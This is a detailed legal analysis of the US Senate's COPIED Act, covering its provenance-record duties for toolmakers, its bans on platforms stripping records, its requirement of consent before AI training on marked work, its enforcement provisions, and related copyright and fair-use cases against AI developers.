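# The COPIED Act, a US Senate bill on AI content provenance and consent for AI training

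## What the bill is and how it would be enforced

The COPIED Act (Content Origin Protection and Integrity from Edited and Deepfaked Media Act) is a US Senate bill about AI-made media and the human work used to train AI. It would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards, foster voluntary standards for recording where digital content comes from. Companies that sell creative software or AI generators would have to let users attach such a record to what they make. The bill would restrict removing these records and forbid anyone to knowingly use a work that carries one to train AI for commercial purposes without the owner's consent.

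Senator Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, introduced the bill as S. 4674 on July 11, 2024, together with Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, and Martin Heinrich, a New Mexico Democrat. It died in the Senate Commerce Committee, according to the *Bill Sponsors* page on LegiScan, a legislation-tracking site. The same senators reintroduced it as S. 1396 on April 9, 2025. The new bill was still in the Commerce Committee on August 12, 2026, according to *119th Congress — IP Legislation Overview* (2026), a tracker from the Intellectual Property Owners Association. *How the next Congress will tackle AI copyright questions* (Giella, 2026) listed it in late November among the session's copyright proposals. It has not become law and will lapse when the 119th Congress ends in early January 2027.

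The U.S. Senate's *Content Origin Protection and Integrity from Edited and Deepfaked Media Act* (2025), S. 1396, matches the Senate's 2024 version apart from the year in the title, so what lawyers wrote about the text in 2024 also applies to S. 1396.

### Two complaints, one record

Section 2 of the bill is a "sense of Congress", a nonbinding statement of opinion, in which the sponsors explain why they think a law is needed. They say audiences find it "increasingly difficult to assess the nature, origins, and authenticity of digital content" that algorithms have produced or altered. They also say developers train AI systems on the work of journalists, publishers, broadcasters and artists, and that the results compete "unfairly in the digital marketplace" with the originals. They attribute both problems to too little visibility into how AI systems work and what they were trained on, and to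 the absence of agreed standards for building them.

These are separate grievances with separate victims, and a legislature could require labelling without regulating training, or the reverse. The TRAIN Act, another bill in the same Congress, deals only with training. It would let copyright owners use subpoenas to find out whether a developer used their works, according to *Generative Artificial Intelligence and Copyright Law* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for members of Congress. The COPIED Act addresses both grievances through the provenance record, a machine-readable account of a file's origin and history. A reader could check the record to learn whether a picture was AI-generated. A developer who finds a record on a photograph would need consent before training on it. The training rule would not protect work that never had a record.

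Section 2 makes a weak case for that rule, though. It never mentions consent or payment, and the remedy it names is "consensus-based standards", which the sponsors expect to reduce the harms, encourage innovation and put the United States in the lead. Standards can help viewers spot fakes, but they don't by themselves make developers ask permission.

The word "unfairly" also presupposes an answer to whether AI training is fair use, the doctrine that permits some copying without permission. Courts have not settled this question. Copyright owners have filed more than 150 lawsuits against AI companies in the United States, according to a survey that the Congressional Research Service cites. Many AI companies and the White House hold that training is fair use. Judges have disagreed about whether competition from AI output counts as a harm under that doctrine when the output copies no particular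 work.

### The sponsors

The Senate Commerce Committee's July 2024 press release for the launch, *Cantwell, Blackburn, Heinrich Introduce Legislation to Increase Transparency, Combat AI Deepfakes*, identifies Cantwell as the committee's chair, Blackburn as a committee member, and Heinrich as a member of the bipartisan Senate AI Working Group. The working group had published a roadmap for AI legislation two months earlier. *Bipartisan Group of Senators Introduce Bill to Address AI Deepfakes*, from the law firm Mintz, notes that the roadmap had already raised deepfakes, transparency about synthetic media, and consent for the use of creators' work in training. The COPIED Act addresses largely the same issues.

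Republicans controlled the Senate when the bill was introduced a second time. Ted Cruz of Texas chaired the committee and Cantwell was its ranking member, the senior member from the minority party, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz, Cantwell Announce Commerce Subcommittee Rosters for 119th Congress*. The chair largely decides which bills the committee votes on. Blackburn chaired the subcommittee on consumer protection, technology and data privacy. The committee's April 2025 press release, *Cantwell, Blackburn, Heinrich Reintroduce Bipartisan Bill to Increase Transparency, Combat AI Deepfakes*, still calls Cantwell "Chair", apparently because it was adapted from the release for the first introduction. The same release quotes the National Association of Broadcasters, which correctly thanks "Ranking Member Cantwell".

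Blackburn will not be in the Senate for a third attempt at the bill in the next Congress. Skinner (2026) reported in *Marsha Blackburn Senate exit* that she won the Tennessee governor's race in November 2026 and takes office in January.

### What the terms mean

Most of the bill depends on a few definitions in section 3. "Content provenance information", the provenance record, is "state-of-the-art, machine-readable information" that documents the origin and history of a piece of digital content. For a news photograph, it might list the camera, the time of exposure, the agency and each later edit. Because the state of the art changes, a court might one day have to decide whether an old-fashioned caption field, which many photographs already carry, qualifies.

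"Watermarking" means embedding information in the content itself, in a way meant to be hard to remove, so that somebody can later verify the content's authenticity or origin. A provenance record, by contrast, is usually attached to the file. It can hold a lot of detail but is easily lost, for instance when somebody takes a screenshot. A watermark is part of the pixels or sound, so it tends to survive copying better but can hold much less. A watermark can also point to a fuller record stored elsewhere.

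Watermarks and content provenance information also differ in legal weight. In the U.S. Senate text, NIST's standards, research and public education cover watermarking, but the word does not appear in section 6, which contains the duties and bans. A watermark would therefore be protected against removal only if it also counted as content provenance information, as one that identifies a file's origin plausibly would.

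The bill defines "synthetic content" as information wholly generated by algorithms, including AI, and "synthetically-modified content" as information significantly modified by them. Both definitions cover algorithms other than AI, so a picture edited heavily with an ordinary photo filter could arguably count as synthetically-modified content.

The COPIED Act would not ban deepfakes, although Blackburn presented it as a defence for artists against them. The bill defines a "deepfake" as synthetic or synthetically-modified content that looks authentic to a reasonable person and creates a false impression. Outside the title and this definition, the term appears only once, in the provision for a public education campaign.

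"Covered content" means a digital representation of any work of authorship of a kind that copyright law protects, such as text, images, audio or video. An AI-generated picture with no human author probably falls outside this definition. The Congressional Research Service reports that a federal appeals court held in March 2025 that the Copyright Act requires a human author. Such a picture could therefore carry a provenance record without being covered content, which affects who can sue.

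A "covered platform" is a website or app available to users in the United States that meets either of two thresholds:

- at least $50 million in annual revenue, or
- at least 25 million monthly active users in at least three of the 12 months before the conduct at issue.

The bill lists social networks, video services, search engines and content aggregators as examples of covered platforms, but any website can qualify. A newspaper site with $60 million in revenue and two million readers would be covered, as would a free site with hardly any revenue that had more than 25 million users in three months of the preceding year. The definition does not limit this count to American users. Some of the publishers the bill is meant to help would therefore be subject to its rules for platforms.

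### When each rule would start

The bill's provisions would take effect at different times. Toolmakers would have to offer provenance records starting two years after enactment, and NIST would have one year to carry out its education campaign. The bill sets no deadline for the standards. It also sets no delay for the bans on stripping records and on training without consent, so these would normally take effect on the day the bill became law.

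If S. 1396 had become law on the day it was introduced, April 9, 2025, its bans would have applied immediately. NIST's campaign would have been due by April 9, 2026, and toolmakers would have had until April 9, 2027 to comply. NIST might have finished its standards at any time during those two years, or later. Until then, platforms and AI developers would have had to decide for themselves what a "state-of-the-art" record looks like and which of their files carried one.

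Legally, no duty depends on the standards, which are voluntary. Toolmakers need only take them "into consideration". The two-year delay would give toolmakers time to build, and perhaps NIST time to advise them. Platforms and developers would get no such delay.

### Who could sue, and for what

Section 7 divides enforcement among the states, the owners of marked work, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer-protection agency. The FTC would treat a breach of the act as a breach of an agency rule against unfair or deceptive practices, a common arrangement in American consumer law. The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive practice, but it can seek civil penalties from a company that knowingly breaks such a rule. It would act mainly by referring cases to the Justice Department, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's 2025 one-page summary,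 *The Content Origin Protection and Integrity from Edited and Deepfaked Media Act*. It would have its usual jurisdiction, which excludes banks and most nonprofits.

A state attorney general could sue in federal court on behalf of the state's residents to stop the conduct, enforce compliance with the act, or obtain damages, restitution, or other relief the court finds appropriate. The state would have to send the FTC its complaint before filing, or notify the agency immediately afterwards if advance notice was not feasible. The FTC could then join the case and appeal the result. While the FTC had its own case pending against a company, no attorney general could sue that company under the act over the same violation.

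Owners of covered content that carries a provenance record could sue anyone who unlawfully removes the record, or who uses the work without consent to train AI or generate synthetic content. Only the FTC and the states could take action against toolmakers who fail to offer provenance records. A winning owner could get a declaration or an injunction, compensatory damages, and reasonable legal costs, including lawyers' fees. If a state had also sued over the violation, the court would subtract the owner's damages from the state's.

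The owner would have four years to sue from the day they discovered the facts or should have discovered them. Starting the period at discovery suits training cases, because years may pass before an author learns what was in a dataset.

The bill sets no fixed sum per work, so a plaintiff would have to prove a loss. Under copyright law, owners who registered their works in time can claim such sums, called statutory damages, without proving one. For a single photograph among billions of training images, the loss might be no more than a modest licence fee. Legal fees and the threat of an injunction would then put more pressure on a developer than the damages. Suing would be easier in one respect, because the bill does not require owners to register a work first, whereas copyright law generally does.

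The bill gives a private right to sue to a person who owns covered content "that has" a provenance record, and a defendant might argue that a stripped copy no longer has one. The natural reply is that the owner's original still does, but the bill's wording leaves this unclear.

The right to sue also depends on owning the work, which excludes some people who might expect protection. An actor whose face appears in a deepfake often owns neither the fake nor the footage used to make it. A viewer deceived by a missing label doesn't own the work either. If someone strips the provenance record from a wholly AI-made image, there may be no private plaintiff, because the image is probably not covered content. In that case, only the FTC and the states could act. The Senate Commerce Committee summary says the bill would allow suits to enforce "prohibitions on impersonation", but the bill contains no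 such prohibition.

Section 8 preserves copyright owners' rights under other laws, so a photographer could presumably sue under both the act and copyright law over the same picture. If a court struck down part of the act, such as the training ban, section 9 would keep the rest in force.

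## Marking content and the ban on removing the marks

A photographer takes a picture of a flooded street, an agency editor crops and brightens it, and a newspaper posts it on a large social network. The COPIED Act would put duties on the camera maker, the maker of the editing software and the network, but almost none on the photographer or the editor.

### In the camera

The bill does not name a technology, but the most likely provenance record for this picture is a Content Credential, a signed record that follows the C2PA standard. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, an industry group, publishes that standard. Six companies, including Microsoft, Adobe and the BBC, began the work in 2021, and the group now lists hundreds of members, according to The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025). Leica's M11-P became the first consumer camera with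 Content Credentials in October 2023, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026).

When a photographer takes a picture, the camera writes a list of statements about it, such as which device took it and when. It adds a hash, a short code calculated from the image data. If the data changes, the same calculation gives a different code. The camera then signs the list, using a secret key to produce a second code that only the key's holder could have made. A certificate identifies the holder. Together, these form a manifest, which is normally stored in the image file.

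To check the picture, a reader's software verifies the signature, which shows whether anyone has changed the list since the camera signed it. The software also recalculates the hash and compares it with the one in the manifest. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026), a critique of C2PA, points out that this second check skips part of the file, called the exclusion range, so somebody could alter the data there without triggering a warning.

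A picture with a valid credential can also mislead. A photograph of a staged rescue gets the same valid signature as a photograph of a real one. Signers can add credentials to old files and state whatever they choose about the files' history. How much to believe a record therefore depends on how much the reader trusts the signer, according to *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026).

Section 6(a) would require the camera maker to let users attach such a record. The requirement would apply to anyone who commercially supplies a tool whose primary purpose is "creating or substantially modifying covered content". If a user chose to attach a record, the supplier would have to take reasonable security measures, as far as technically feasible, to keep it machine-readable and hard to remove. A camera maker could probably comply by building in Content Credentials and a menu setting to switch them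 on.

Public Knowledge, an advocacy group that opposes the bill, complained in July 2024 that the same words cover "basic office software, your cell phone's camera app, and Photoshop". That seems right. The phrase "primary purpose" might exempt the phone itself, which does many other things, but probably not its camera app. A word processor exists to create text, which counts as covered content. The bill covers only platforms above a certain size, but it sets no minimum size for toolmakers, so a two-person company selling a note-taking app would have the same duty as Microsoft.

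The best reply is that the duty is light, since the toolmaker only has to offer an option, and the words "reasonable" and "technically feasible" limit how much protection it must build. The rule doesn't cover hobbyists who give software away with no commercial purpose. This reply is stronger for cameras than for office software, because a photo file can hold a provenance record, while someone who copies a paragraph out of a document will usually leave the record behind.

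### At the editing desk

Adobe builds Content Credentials into its Creative Cloud programs, so the agency's editor can add a second manifest that lists the crop and the brightening and links back to the camera's manifest. Under the bill, Adobe would have to offer this for the same reason Leica would.

A separate paragraph of section 6(a) covers tools whose primary purpose is making synthetic or synthetically-modified content. These tools' records must be able to show that the content is synthetic or modified. An image generator clearly falls under this paragraph. Editing software might fall under both paragraphs, because the bill counts significant changes made by any algorithm as synthetic modification.

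Either way, the editor could leave the option off. The bill would not require her to carry the camera's record into the new file, and the software company would have to protect a record only after a user had chosen to include one.

The bill would not make labelling mandatory, though even some supporters have described it that way. In the Senate Commerce Committee's launch release, the president of the National Music Publishers' Association said the bill "ensures that AI-generated content is clearly identified". The committee's summary more accurately describes toolmakers giving users "the option to attach" a record. Someone who generated a fake picture of the same flood could decline the option and post the fake unmarked without breaking the marking rules.

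Public Knowledge argued that such an "optional opt-in" system would leave people less able to understand what they see online. A missing credential leaves a picture's origin unresolved, as *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) explains, but viewers who get used to seeing marks on AI pictures may start to assume that unmarked ones are real.

One reply is that NIST's education campaign could teach people what a missing record means, though a one-off campaign seems likely to have only a modest effect on how people habitually think. A stronger reply is that the freedom to decline a record protects privacy. In *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI*, Masnick (2026) retells a scenario from the human rights group WITNESS, in which a documentary filmmaker gives her name and email address when she installs C2PA-enabled software. She later wants to pass damning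 footage to reporters anonymously, but the record could expose her. C2PA (2025) also describes adoption of its standard as opt-in.

But that reply justifies leaving out names much better than it justifies leaving out the fact that a picture is synthetic, which need not identify anyone. The bill lets users leave out both, so Public Knowledge's objection holds for the deceptive fakes that worry the sponsors. The marking rules would help the agency, which wants people to believe its flood picture, more than they would help viewers trying to spot a fake one.

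### On the platform

The record usually disappears when the newspaper uploads the picture to a social network. The network typically makes a smaller, more compressed copy so that the page loads quickly, and the software that does this often saves only the image and drops the manifest. Copying the old manifest to the new file would not help, because the image data has changed and the hash would no longer match. A screenshot also lacks the record, because it is a new file. Watermarks generally survive such copying better, although a determined person can often remove them too.

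A platform that wanted to keep the record could store the original and let readers open it, or sign a new manifest that lists the resizing. Section 6(b), which contains two bans, determines whether the platform would have to keep the record.

The first prohibition applies to everyone. It forbids people to "knowingly remove, alter, tamper with, or disable" a provenance record to further an unfair or deceptive practice in or affecting commerce. A reader who screenshots the flood picture for her sister would not violate it. A shop that strips out the photographer's record and sells prints as its own work probably would. A prankster who removes an "AI-generated" record to fool the neighbours is a harder case, because the deception may have too little to do with commerce.

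The second ban applies only to covered platforms. Unlike the first, it applies even if the platform does not know it is removing the marks and does not intend to deceive anyone, so a platform could violate it by running an automatic resizing routine that strips them.

The only exception is for research to improve the platform's own security, and the removal must be necessary, proportionate and limited to that purpose. There is no exception for privacy, so if the filmmaker uploaded a clip and then noticed her name in its record, the network could not delete the record at her request without legal risk, although she could lawfully have removed it herself before posting. The bill also doesn't specify what a platform should do with a forged record, such as one that falsely marks a genuine flood picture as AI-made.

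The bill bans removing or altering a record, and also separating it from the picture so that it "cannot be accessed by users". A larger uncertainty is whether the quoted words apply to the whole ban or only to separation. If they apply to the whole ban, a network could resize the picture and show the record behind a button. Otherwise, resizing might count as unlawful removal even when every reader can still open the record. The first reading is more sensible, since the second would threaten ordinary image compression, but the drafters could have made this clear.

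Under either reading, the network would only have to avoid taking the record away from its users. It would not have to label the picture.

### How platforms treat credentials now

The Washington Post tested this in October 2025. Its reporters made a video with Sora, OpenAI's video generator, and confirmed that the file carried a Content Credential with the words "Created using Generative AI". They then posted it to eight social platforms with the default settings, and all eight stripped the credential. Only YouTube gave viewers any notice, in a description that they had to click to open.

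One clip from one generator can't show how often platforms strip credentials, but all eight platforms stripped them from this clip, and several of the companies involved helped run the coalition behind the standard. OpenAI describes C2PA's approach as helping information travel securely with the content, but in this test the information was lost at upload. If the bill had been law, all eight platforms would probably have been in breach. The ban has no transition period, so they would have needed to rebuild their upload systems before enactment.

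Larger audits have measured how often platforms label AI content, rather than whether the provenance record survives. In autumn 2025, Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, made 516 posts with AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, about a third. In a second audit in early 2026, Indicator posted more than 200 items made with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI. LinkedIn and Pinterest each labelled 67%, YouTube about half, and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images.

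Some of these failures began before the upload. For instance, Meta did not seem to be adding Content Credentials to images and videos from its own AI site. Others came from mismatched formats. IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, found that Instagram apparently looked for a label in ordinary photo metadata and ignored C2PA, while LinkedIn did the reverse. Pinterest read both but could not interpret the more complex C2PA statements that Google used.

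The COPIED Act would fix only part of this problem. Meta would have to offer users a provenance record, and Instagram would have to leave that record intact. But Instagram would not have to read the record or show a label, so Indicator's low scores could continue even with full compliance.

### What NIST would do

Section 4 would direct NIST, a standards agency, to set up a public-private partnership to work on the problem of mismatched formats. The partnership would help develop voluntary, consensus-based standards for provenance records, watermarking, synthetic content detection and the use of data to train AI. It would also develop ways to measure how well detection and labelling tools work, including by having testers attack them. NIST would consult the Register of Copyrights and the director of the Patent and Trademark Office.

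The Senate bill would also have NIST organise "grand challenges and prizes" with the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (the Pentagon's research arm) and the National Science Foundation. Some would reward better detection, and others defences against tampering with watermarks and provenance records. Section 5 adds the education campaign and a research programme on how robust these technologies are. The bill authorises no money for any of this, so the size of the prizes and campaign would depend on NIST's existing budget or later decisions by Congress.

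Public Knowledge objected that the bill assumes agencies can quickly solve hard technical problems, and noted that some researchers think reliable detection is impossible. But the bill only requires NIST to "facilitate" the work, sets no deadline, and allows for a prize to go unclaimed.

NIST would have earlier work to build on. In November 2024 it published *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content*, a survey of methods for recording provenance, watermarking, detecting AI output and testing such tools. It has also run an evaluation programme, NIST GenAI, that tests how well detectors can tell AI output from human work. Neither is a standard that a camera maker could follow. The most useful next step might be to agree on which version of C2PA everyone should read and write, since IPTC found companies using different ones.

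### California's rule

California already has stricter rules for AI generators than the bill proposes. Its AI Transparency Act, SB 942, requires large providers to put a hidden provenance mark in the images, video and audio that their systems generate, whether or not the user wants one. An October 2025 amendment, AB 853, will require large platforms to let users inspect provenance data and will prohibit them from knowingly stripping data that follows a widely adopted standard, as far as technically feasible.

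The platform rules do not take effect until January 1, 2027, under AB 853 as enacted, although the Post's report put their start in 2026. A network that removed the flood picture's credential in early December 2026 was therefore not breaking them.

California's ban is also milder than the COPIED Act's, which lacks the qualifiers "knowingly" and "technically feasible" in its rule for platforms. The bill does not expressly override state law, so a national platform could have to comply with both bans.

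### What copyright law already forbids

The sponsors argue for a federal ban on the ground that no similar law exists. The Senate Commerce Committee's launch release says "there is no law that prohibits" stripping a provenance record or interfering with it. That claim was too broad even in 2024, because Section 1202 of the Copyright Act restricts the removal of copyright management information. Congress passed that section in 1998 as part of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA). It covers titles, the names of authors and owners, terms of use and other identifying details that accompany a work. If the flood picture's credential contains the photographer's name, federal law already limits who may remove it.

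These limits on removal are narrow, however. A claimant must show that the defendant removed the information intentionally and without authority, and that the defendant knew, or had reasonable grounds to know, that the removal would induce, enable, facilitate or conceal copyright infringement. A network that drops metadata to make pages load faster can deny the second point, and sometimes the first. Much of a provenance record, such as the list of edits or a statement that AI made the picture, may also fall outside the definition of protected information. If nobody owns copyright in an AI-made picture, there is no infringement of it for the removal to enable or conceal.

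A photographer's case against the picture agency Shutterstock shows how much the intent requirement matters. According to the Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center, a New York court rejected his claim over removed copyright information because he had no evidence that the company had the necessary knowledge or intent. *2nd Circuit Revives Photographer's Shutterstock Suit For DMCA Safe Harbor Questions* (Mealey's, 2026) reports that the appeals court upheld that part of the decision in February 2026. Under the COPIED Act's platform ban, a photographer whose picture carried a provenance record would not have to prove knowledge or intent.

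Claims against AI companies have had mixed results in the lower courts. Crouch (2024), in *Raw Story v. OpenAI*, called them some of the weakest copyright claims against AI. Since then, a New York judge has let claims of intentional removal against OpenAI go forward, in December 2025 (Sookman, 2025), while a California judge dismissed a 3D artist's suit against Meta but allowed the artist to try again (Law360, *Meta Staves Off 3D Artist's AI Training Suit, For Now*).

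Two appeals courts ruled in the autumn of 2026. In the first case, programmers whose public code helped to train GitHub Copilot, an AI coding tool, alleged that it sometimes reproduced their code almost word for word without their names and licence terms. In *Doe v. GitHub, Inc*, Judge Miller (2026) wrote for the Ninth Circuit on September 16 that the programmers had standing, meaning a sufficient risk of injury to sue, but no valid claim. The court held that Copilot creates a new work that never contained the names and terms, so it does not "remove or alter" anything from an existing copy. The court did not decide whether removing them while preparing training data would break the law, because the programmers had forfeited that argument.

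A few months earlier, Bersh (2026), in *Beyond Infringement*, had read section 1202 more broadly, as requiring anyone who copies a work to copy the information with it. The Ninth Circuit's reading could also matter for the COPIED Act, whose bans use the same verbs, "remove" and "alter". An AI company could argue that its generator removed no record from the flood picture by producing a near-copy of it.

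The second ruling concerned the training data. Two news outlets, Raw Story and AlterNet, accused OpenAI of stripping authors' names and other details from thousands of articles before using them to train ChatGPT. A district court dismissed the case in 2024 for lack of standing, but the Second Circuit revived it on December 4, 2026 (Patton, 2026, *US Appeals Court Reopens News Outlets' Copyright Suit Against OpenAI*). According to Raw Story (2026), the judges accepted that extracting the text allegedly involved unauthorised copying, a traditional form of copyright injury, and told the lower court to allow an amended complaint. They did not decide whether OpenAI had broken the law.

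The sponsors are therefore right that a gap exists, though it is smaller than they claimed. The COPIED Act would protect the edit history and the "AI-generated" statement as well as the photographer's name, and owners would not have to prove a link to infringement. If only her name were removed, the photographer might still prefer the older law if she could prove intent, because it allows statutory damages of $2,500 to $25,000 per violation.

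## Consent before marked work is used to train AI

Section 6(c) of the COPIED Act would prohibit anyone from knowingly using work that carries a provenance record for a commercial purpose, either to train AI or to generate synthetic content, without the owner's express, informed consent. The rule would apply to developers of any size.

The provenance record need not mention AI. Some formats let owners state whether they allow training, but a record of only the camera and date would have the same legal effect as a refusal. A photographer who turned on Content Credentials only to prove that her pictures were genuine would also bar commercial developers from training on them unless she expressly consented.

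### What the rule covers

The commercial condition leaves out most academic work, so a university team that trained a model for a scientific paper could ignore the records. It is less clear whether the condition covers a company that gives its model away, because a free release can still serve its business.

The meaning of "knowingly" is less clear. A developer knows that it is training on the files it collected, but it may not know that one file among billions carries a provenance record. If "knowingly" requires knowing about the record, developers would have a reason not to check for one. The test is stricter when somebody has unlawfully removed the record, because it is then enough that the developer "should know" about the removal. A careless developer might therefore be liable for training on an article whose record was removed but not for training on one whose record is intact. A court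 could avoid this odd result by treating deliberate ignorance as knowledge, or by applying "knowingly" only to the use of the work.

The record must be "attached to or associated with" the work. "Associated" suggests that a record stored elsewhere would count, such as one that a watermark points to. The rule still applies after someone removes the record if the removal violated section 6(b), which bans deceptive removal by anyone and nearly all removal by large platforms.

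The restrictions cover much more than training chatbots. The U.S. Senate text applies to any system that uses AI "or an algorithm", which would include a spam filter or a shop's recommendation software. It also covers generating content, even when nothing is trained. A consultant who pasted a marked article into a chatbot and sold the summary would need the owner's consent, as would the operator of an AI search engine that answered questions by rewriting that morning's marked news.

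The bill doesn't define "express, informed consent", but a line buried in a social network's terms of service might not be enough. The developer would also have to follow the owner's terms of use, including any on payment. Consent must come from "the person who owns the covered content", but the terms are set by "the owner of copyright". These are usually the same person. If a newspaper owned the file of a freelancer's photograph and she kept the copyright, though, a developer might need the newspaper's consent and also have to follow the photographer's terms.

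The bill does not address models trained before it becomes law. Courts normally presume that a new statute does not apply retroactively, so a developer could probably keep selling an old model but would need consent to train the next one on the same marked files.

### One newspaper archive

Suppose a newspaper has published 1,000 articles, and a company collects one copy of each from around the web to train a chatbot that it sells. The figures in this example are invented.

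| Copies in the company's dataset | Would section 6(c) require consent? |
|---|---|
| 200 that still carry records | Yes, if the use is "knowing" |
| 180 whose records a large news app removed | Yes, if the company knew or should have known |
| 120 whose records a small blog dropped without deceiving anyone | Probably not |
| 500 older articles that never had records | No |

The newspaper could argue that the company should have known about the 180 because it had also crawled the newspaper's own site, where the same articles carry records. It could add that all eight large platforms in The Washington Post's test stripped a credential, so a developer could hardly assume that files from such sites never had one.

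The consent requirement does not cover the 120 copies from the blog, because the blog broke neither ban. The newspaper might argue that the record on its own site is still "associated with" the copies. But a court might well disagree, because that reading would leave little need for the bill's separate wording on stripped work.

Copyright law alone would govern the 500, and most of many newspapers' archives would fall in this group. Publishers suing OpenAI assert rights in 10.8 million works, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026). They presumably published most of these before news organisations began attaching records. A newspaper could mark its old articles now, since the bill doesn't require a record to date from publication. That would help against future downloads, but probably not against copies a company already holds.

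The bill's rule also depends on why and how the articles are used. If a historian trained a free search tool on the whole archive for a university project, only copyright law would apply, even to the 200 marked articles. A rival reporter could read those articles and write her own story without breaking the bill's rule, and copyright law would let her reuse the facts. If she had a chatbot rewrite one of the articles for publication, she would need consent under the bill.

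### What the newspaper could win

The newspaper may not be able to sue over the 180 stripped articles, because section 7(c) lets owners sue only over content "that has" a record. The company could argue that this phrase excludes stripped copies, because section 6(c) uses it for marked work and then mentions stripped work separately.

The newspaper could answer that section 7(c) also lets owners sue over uses "in violation of section 6(c)", which include training on work stripped of its records. This is probably the better argument, because the company's reading would let it profit from someone else's unlawful act. If the newspaper lost, it could still sue the app that removed the records, and the FTC or a state could still pursue the company.

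Even a clear win might bring in little money. Suppose the newspaper sues only over the 200 marked articles, and a training licence would have cost $5 per article. Its compensatory damages would be $1,000. Copyright law allows statutory damages of $750 to $30,000 per work, and up to $150,000 per work if the infringement was wilful. If the newspaper had registered all 200 articles in time, the minimum statutory damages would total $150,000.

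The newspaper would get that larger sum only if the training infringed copyright. But even a one-in-a-hundred chance of winning under copyright law would be worth $1,500 on average, more than certain victory under the COPIED Act. If the 200 articles were spread over 20 issues and a court counted each issue as a single work, the minimum copyright award would fall to $15,000. The newspaper would then need a better than one-in-fifteen chance of winning for the copyright claim to be worth more.

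The newspaper could try to raise its damages under the bill by publishing terms that charge $500 an article for training. It would then claim $100,000 as the payment it should have received. A court would probably ask whether anyone had ever paid that price.

### Fair use and the training cases

The copyright claim depends on whether the training was fair use. Judges weigh four factors, as the Congressional Research Service explains:

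- the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial
- the nature of the copied work
- how much of the work the defendant took, and how important that part was
- the effect on the work's market or value

Under the purpose factor, courts ask how "transformative" a use is, meaning how far its purpose differs from the original's. For example, a parody of a song has a different purpose from the song. The Supreme Court has called market effect the most important factor, but no single factor settles every case.

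Two federal judges in California applied this test to generative AI in June 2025, and both found that the training in their cases was fair use. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, authors sued over books that Anthropic had used to train its Claude models. Anthropic had bought and scanned print copies of some books and downloaded others from pirate sites. The judge held that the training was highly transformative, that it reasonably required whole books, and that Claude did not produce infringing copies that would replace the originals. Only the nature of the books, which Anthropic used for their expressive qualities, weighed against fair use.

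Scanning the purchased books was also fair use, but keeping a permanent library of pirated ones was not. In July 2026 the court approved a settlement in which Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to copyright owners and their lawyers. The authors had won only on the pirated library, not on training, so the settlement does not establish that developers must pay to train on books they acquire lawfully.

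In *Kadrey v. Meta*, the judge also called training highly transformative, even though Meta had downloaded the books from pirate libraries. He disagreed with the *Bartz* judge about market harm, reasoning that a flood of AI-written books on the same subjects could hurt an author's sales even if none copied a sentence, and that this harm might defeat fair use in other cases. Meta won because the authors had presented too little evidence of such harm. Contreras (2026), a law professor at the University of Utah, blames "poor lawyering" for the result and reads the decision to mean that such training is usually not fair use.

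The first appeals court ruling reached the opposite result, on quite different facts. ROSS Intelligence built a search engine that answered legal questions with passages from judicial opinions. To train it, a contractor wrote about 25,000 memos, each with a question and several passages labelled from "great" to "irrelevant". The writers based many questions on headnotes, the short summaries of legal points that editors write for Westlaw, a rival research service. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026) wrote for the Third Circuit on September 29 that this was not fair use. ROSS had used the headnotes for a purpose very similar to Westlaw's and wanted to compete with it directly.

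ROSS's system retrieved existing text rather than writing new text, so the Congressional Research Service thinks the ruling may matter little for generative AI. The Copyright Alliance, which represents rightsholders, disagrees in Madigan's *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (2026). Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) calls the decision a disservice to fair use. The Congressional Research Service's narrower reading seems safer, since direct competition with the source was central to the case and most authors don't sell a product like a chatbot.

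No court appears to have ruled on fair use in AI training since then, but a major decision is close. A Manhattan judge must decide whether OpenAI and Microsoft can win the combined lawsuits brought by authors and news publishers without a trial. *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that he accepted 56 briefs from outside groups on November 6.

Much of the argument is about whether developers could realistically buy licences. The Copyright Alliance (2026) argues in its brief that "robust" markets for training licences already exist. Sag (2026), in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag*, replies that licensing is impossible at internet scale. Both may be right, because a developer can license work from a large publisher far more easily than from millions of bloggers.

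Another judge, in California, is weighing music publishers' claims that Anthropic trained on their lyrics. Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says* reports that she appeared open to the company's fair use defence on October 21. Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'* reports that nine days later she called its arguments "slippery" and complained that she could not get clear answers about Claude's outputs.

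Section 6(c) would make most of these disputes irrelevant to marked work. A developer would need consent whether or not its use was transformative, and whether it had bought or pirated the work. An author in the position of the *Kadrey* plaintiffs could win without evidence that AI-generated books were taking her readers, though she would still have to prove a loss to get damages.

### The missing exception

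Public Knowledge called the consent requirement "an end run around copyright law" in July 2024. The blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World made the same point, saying that the liability provision has no exceptions and doesn't mention fair use. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The COPIED Act's Copyright Poison Pill* praised some of the bill's other ideas but recommended that Congress remove liability for training.

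The critics are right about the text. Section 8 preserves owners' existing rights under other laws but does not mention the rights of people who use copyrighted work. A defendant could not easily rely on fair use, which is a defence to copyright infringement, because section 6(c) would create a separate wrong that a company could commit without infringing copyright. A defendant might argue that the Constitution requires a similar exception, because the Supreme Court has described fair use as one of copyright's built-in protections for free speech. Litigating that argument would take a long time, and the outcome would be uncertain.

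Another concern in the blog involved copyright's rule that nobody owns facts or ideas. Suppose a company trained a system to extract election results from marked news articles. Anyone may reuse the results, but the company would need consent because it would be using the articles to train an algorithm.

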